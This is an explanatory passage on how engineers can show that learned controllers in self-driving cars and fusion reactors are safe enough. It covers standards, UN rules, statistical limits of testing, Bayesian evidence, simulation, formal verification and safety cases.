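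ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a self-driving car can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. The robotaxis that drove into wet concrete may have had no such fault. ISO 21448 covers these cases. It requires manufacturers to search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they find, and show that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low. Manufacturers choose and justify the acceptance criterion themselves.

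Two newer documents apply more directly to learned controllers. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a structured safety argument for the whole vehicle and measurements in service that would show if the argument's assumptions were wrong. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, requires developers of AI components in vehicles to specify what each component must do, show that its training data suit the operating domain, test it, and monitor it after release. Neither document sets a maximum failure rate for neural networks.

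### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN rules of June 2026 also rely mainly on argument. The rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this as an alternative to a single performance threshold.

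According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. UN News reports that their simulators must also meet credibility criteria and that each car must record safety-relevant data. A policy trained and tested in the same simulator would therefore need separate evidence that the simulator is realistic.

Countries adopted the same rules under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in all of them. The United States, Canada and China aren't members and voted under a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. UN News had reported a delay of only about a month, but January is consistent with the six-month objection period that began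 on 30 July.

### Which rules apply to a plasma controller?

US fusion rules are still in draft. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed them in February 2026. *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) would bring fusion machines under the existing rules for byproduct material, a category that includes radioactive material made in particle accelerators. The comment period closed in late May. According to the NRC, Congress set a deadline of 31 December 2027, and CATF, an environmental group, doesn't expect final rules until that year.

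Such rules protect people from radiation, so they matter more for the barriers around the plasma and the systems that protect those barriers than for everyday plasma control. The tolerable disruption rates discussed earlier came from designers and economists.

If designers rely on the learned controller to prevent a dangerous accident, it has to meet the IEC 61508 target for that function. If a separate protection system prevents the accident, as in ITER's design, the target applies to that system. The plasma controller can then be ordinary equipment, but designers may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A longer record of good performance doesn't change this limit unless designers build the controller to the standard.

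Even with a protection system, an unreliable controller leads to more unprotected failures because it needs protection more often. If protection fails once in 1,000 demands, a controller that needs it once a day will have an unprotected failure every 2.7 years on average.

Nuclear regulators have published little specifically about learned controllers. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators issued joint principles on AI that base scrutiny on the consequences of a failure and on how independently the AI system acts. A policy that sends 10,000 commands a second acts without human approval, so the level of scrutiny would depend mainly on the consequences of a failure. Requirements for conventional nuclear protection systems can be far stricter than SIL 4. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed one failure in 10 million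 demands, and the system for a later British reactor design was allowed one in a billion.

### The rule of three

How much testing would show that a controller meets a target? Suppose it fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

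$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After $N$ trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/N$. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Turned round, a target rate of $p$ requires about $3/p$ trials:

| Target | Record needed without a failure | Time required |
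|---|---|---|
| 1% of pulses disrupt | 299 pulses | 3 days of back-to-back 15-minute pulses |
| 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 34,000 years on one machine |
| 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night |

The first target is practical, although demonstrating compliance with ITER's limit of about 1 unmitigated disruption in 10,000 pulses would take 30,000 pulses. At ARC's rate of 96 pulses a day, this would take about ten months.

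A controller needs a true disruption rate well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5 percent, half the limit, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 pulses without a disruption. At 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. A single disruption during the test raises the number of pulses needed from 299 to 473.

The rule also assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what testers can conclude without that assumption. If operators run the 299 pulses over ten days, and the condition of the wall and sensors each day decides whether all of that day's pulses succeed or fail, the test contains only ten independent trials. Ten days without a failure would show only that pulses fail on fewer than 26 percent of days.

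### Hundreds of millions of miles

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report. It is the report's most optimistic case because it assumes no deaths. If a fleet does have fatal crashes, measuring its death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers is harder still. If their death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, a test needs about 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at 95 percent confidence. If it is only 5 percent below, the test needs 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. Less severe events are easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a car's injury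 rate is no higher than human drivers'.

In one estimate, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. On a mailing list for safety engineers, the software researcher Derek Jones called this "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place, and a company can't answer that through mass deployment.

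Waymo's growth makes the objection stronger than it was in 2016. At 4 million miles a week, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but it would need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion. Both calculations assume that the cars, their software and the roads stay the same. Strigini agrees that this assumption is usually wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful because a claim that lacks enough evidence even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

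### A million years of testing

Engineers faced the same problem with aircraft software long before self-driving cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for the first failure when testing one copy is 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once shortens the wait to 114 years.

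Extrapolating from a program's improvement as developers find and fix faults, a common suggestion, can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

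*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military control system, testers spent 12 times as long to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and confirming that it hasn't takes another long period of testing. Retraining a neural network may be worse than fixing conventional software, since it can change the policy's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault.

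They also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$ is

$$P = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A plasma controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and a 10 percent chance of surviving the next 9,000. To expect a billion hours without failure, an observer would need to have already seen about a billion.

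Faster computers have weakened part of this argument. Gigaflow, the driving simulator described earlier, simulates 42 years of driving per hour on one machine, so it could cover 34,000 years in about five weeks. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the simulator behaves like the real system and correctly recognises failures.

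They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that testing the complete system may be enough where engineers can automate the tests or trust a realistic simulation, but that cars constantly interact with widely varying surroundings. A tokamak that repeats a few scenarios is closer to the first case if its simulator is accurate near the plasma's limits.

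### How much can earlier confidence add?

Engineers already know something about a car before it is tested on the road. Bayesian statistics can combine their starting belief with the test results, but the answer depends heavily on that belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90 percent confident the car meets a design goal. The method then uses whichever starting belief is least favourable to the car while still consistent with that statement.

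Let $\epsilon$ be the design goal, $\theta$ the confidence before testing that the car meets it, and $p$ the failure rate that the company wants to demonstrate with confidence $c$. With no failures, the required distance is approximately

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\left[\ln\frac{c}{1-c}-\ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right].$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and $\epsilon$ a hundred times lower. For 95 percent confidence, the formula gives:

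| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Someone who is already 95 percent confident needs no road test. The method can reduce the required mileage by three-quarters, but only if there is strong evidence of another kind first. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. An observer who has only 1,000 hours of testing and wants to expect a million hours without a failure must believe that figure before testing begins.

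Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify, such as one that stops the car. But if 5 percent of the controller's failures also disable that system, it can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 20. The controller would have to provide the other factor of five.

A failure during testing also adds many miles to the testing this method requires. To claim a death rate of 0.41 per 100 million miles after one death, a company that began with 90 percent confidence needs 3.9 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian analysis with no strong starting belief needs about 1.2 billion.

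A company can also gather evidence by deploying cars in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping, to limit early operation and expand it as safe driving justifies more confidence. By the simple formula above, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death has about a 91 percent chance of driving another million without one. That may justify the next million miles, but not the next billion. Strigini raises the ethical question of whether people who share the road with the first cars should bear more of the risk so that later users can benefit.

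### When the software or the conditions change

A clean record applies only to the software version and conditions that produced it. Suppose a company with Waymo's mileage released a new driving policy every month and counted only the current version's miles. Each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, the rule of three would show only that its death rate is below 17 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

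Discarding all the old evidence after a small update seems wasteful, but counting all of it assumes that the new version is at least as safe. An update can make a car worse at something it used to handle, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles the new version must drive, depending on how confident engineers are that it is no worse. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in the table above, the new one needs another 19 million miles at 99 percent confidence and 170 million at 80 percent.

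The second figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the old version started with 90 percent confidence that it met the design goal, while the new one starts with only the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse. An 80 percent chance that an update did no harm leaves a 20 percent chance that it did, which only miles driven with the new version can rule out.

The same reasoning applies when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the example of a car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In winter, 14 percent of scenarios are adverse, compared with 9 percent in summer, which supports 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter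 evidence helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

Past failure-free operation is easier to use as evidence when new conditions are no worse than the old ones. A self-driving car company moving from summer to winter driving has no reason to assume this. Neither does a tokamak team that raises the plasma current, so most of its failure-free pulses at low current would be weak evidence of its controller's reliability at high current.

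### Simulating mostly dangerous situations

Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often their simulated humanoid fell. The same method can reduce the number of simulated trips needed to test a self-driving car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out close ahead in one of every million simulated trips, and the car hits 1 percent of these pedestrians. That is an average of one such collision per 100 million trips. Measuring that rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 collisions, or 9.6 billion ordinary trips. If every simulated trip includes the pedestrian, about 9,600 trips are enough, and the tester divides the measured collision rate by one million to get the rate for ordinary trips.

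The method is harder to apply to real traffic because a dangerous situation usually develops over many seconds from the actions of several road users. A tester has to choose which road users should act differently, and when.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) addresses this problem by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding traffic to test the car. Most moments in traffic carry no danger and are useless for this training, so the researchers removed them from the training data and linked the critical moments together. The trained traffic behaves normally most of the time and occasionally makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. The researchers then correct the crash rate for the extra danger.

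Researchers tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. A 1,000-fold speed-up would cut 11 billion miles of driving to 11 million, and a 100,000-fold speed-up would cut it to 110,000, which a small test fleet could drive.

The correction depends on knowing how often real drivers behave in each way, and the search can miss other kinds of danger. In the pedestrian example, suppose the car also mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and causes a crash in one of every 10 million trips. Tests that all feature a pedestrian may never include that shadow. The estimate would then remain one failure in 100 million trips, although the true rate would be 11 times as high. Similarly, engineers could test a plasma controller against thousands of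 vertical disturbances but never against a faulty power supply.

### Proving that a neural controller works

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. A verifier treats the trained network as a fixed formula and calculates bounds on its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Take the plant from earlier sections, whose error grows by 20 percent per step when left alone. Suppose the verifier proves that, throughout the operating domain, the network's correction is between 0.3 and 2.1 times the error. Each step then multiplies the error by a number between

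$$1.2-2.1=-0.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.2-0.3=0.9.$$

The error therefore shrinks by at least 10 percent per step from every starting point in the domain. Testing alone could not establish this, because there are infinitely many starting points.

The proof holds only for the modelled plant. If the real coils are half as strong as the model assumes, the weakest correction removes only 15 percent of the error per step, and the error can grow by 5 percent. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. In 2011 they added that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so engineers couldn't say how much confidence a proof deserves. A verifier can check a range of coil strengths, but someone has to choose the range, just as someone has to choose the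 uncertainty set in robust training.

The other difficulty is that larger systems are harder to verify. In 2017 a program called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. Later tools can handle much larger networks when the question concerns a single output. Proving properties of a network and its plant over many steps is harder, because the bounds loosen at every step. Standard test problems of this kind typically have about a dozen state variables at most, enough to describe a drone's position, orientation and speed. If a verifier divides the range of each variable into ten parts, 12 variables give a trillion combinations. Better tools avoid checking every combination, but the difficulty still rises steeply with the number of variables. The policy on DIII-D could read 114 magnetic sensors, and a camera has millions of pixels.

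A driving policy that works from a list of nearby vehicles is easier to prove safe than one that works from images. But the proof assumes that the list is correct, so it doesn't cover a failure to detect a pedestrian. Another option, described earlier, is to verify a small safety filter instead of the policy.

### The safety case and its critics

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence because each has a gap that another can partly fill. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that claims must be explicit because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

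The safety case for a car that must not hit pedestrians in daylight below 30 miles an hour might include a proof that its braking filter works if the brakes can slow the car at a rate of at least 4 metres per second squared. Road measurements would have to show how often roads are too slippery for that. Simulation could estimate how often the cameras miss a pedestrian, and road data could test whether the simulation is realistic. The company would also state what it will monitor after release and which results would make it withdraw the cars.

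This structure makes assumptions visible but doesn't strengthen weak evidence. Even if the proof is perfect, the case can't support a failure rate of one in a million if poor grip defeats the brakes once in 100,000 emergencies. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining a good development record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The pieces of evidence may also share an error, for example if they all depend on the same simulator.

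The best-known criticism of safety cases followed the loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and treated the case largely as paperwork. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this risk is built into the method, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, when they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

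Independent reviewers who search for counterexamples can reduce this bias, and the UN rules require audits of the manufacturer's safety management. A learned controller is harder to review than the Nimrod was. The Nimrod's reviewers could have traced a fuel pipe on a drawing, but reviewers can't read a neural network's weights and see that it will drive past a school bus. They have to find that failure in a test, or the company has to notice the first violation on the road and treat it as evidence against its own safety case.
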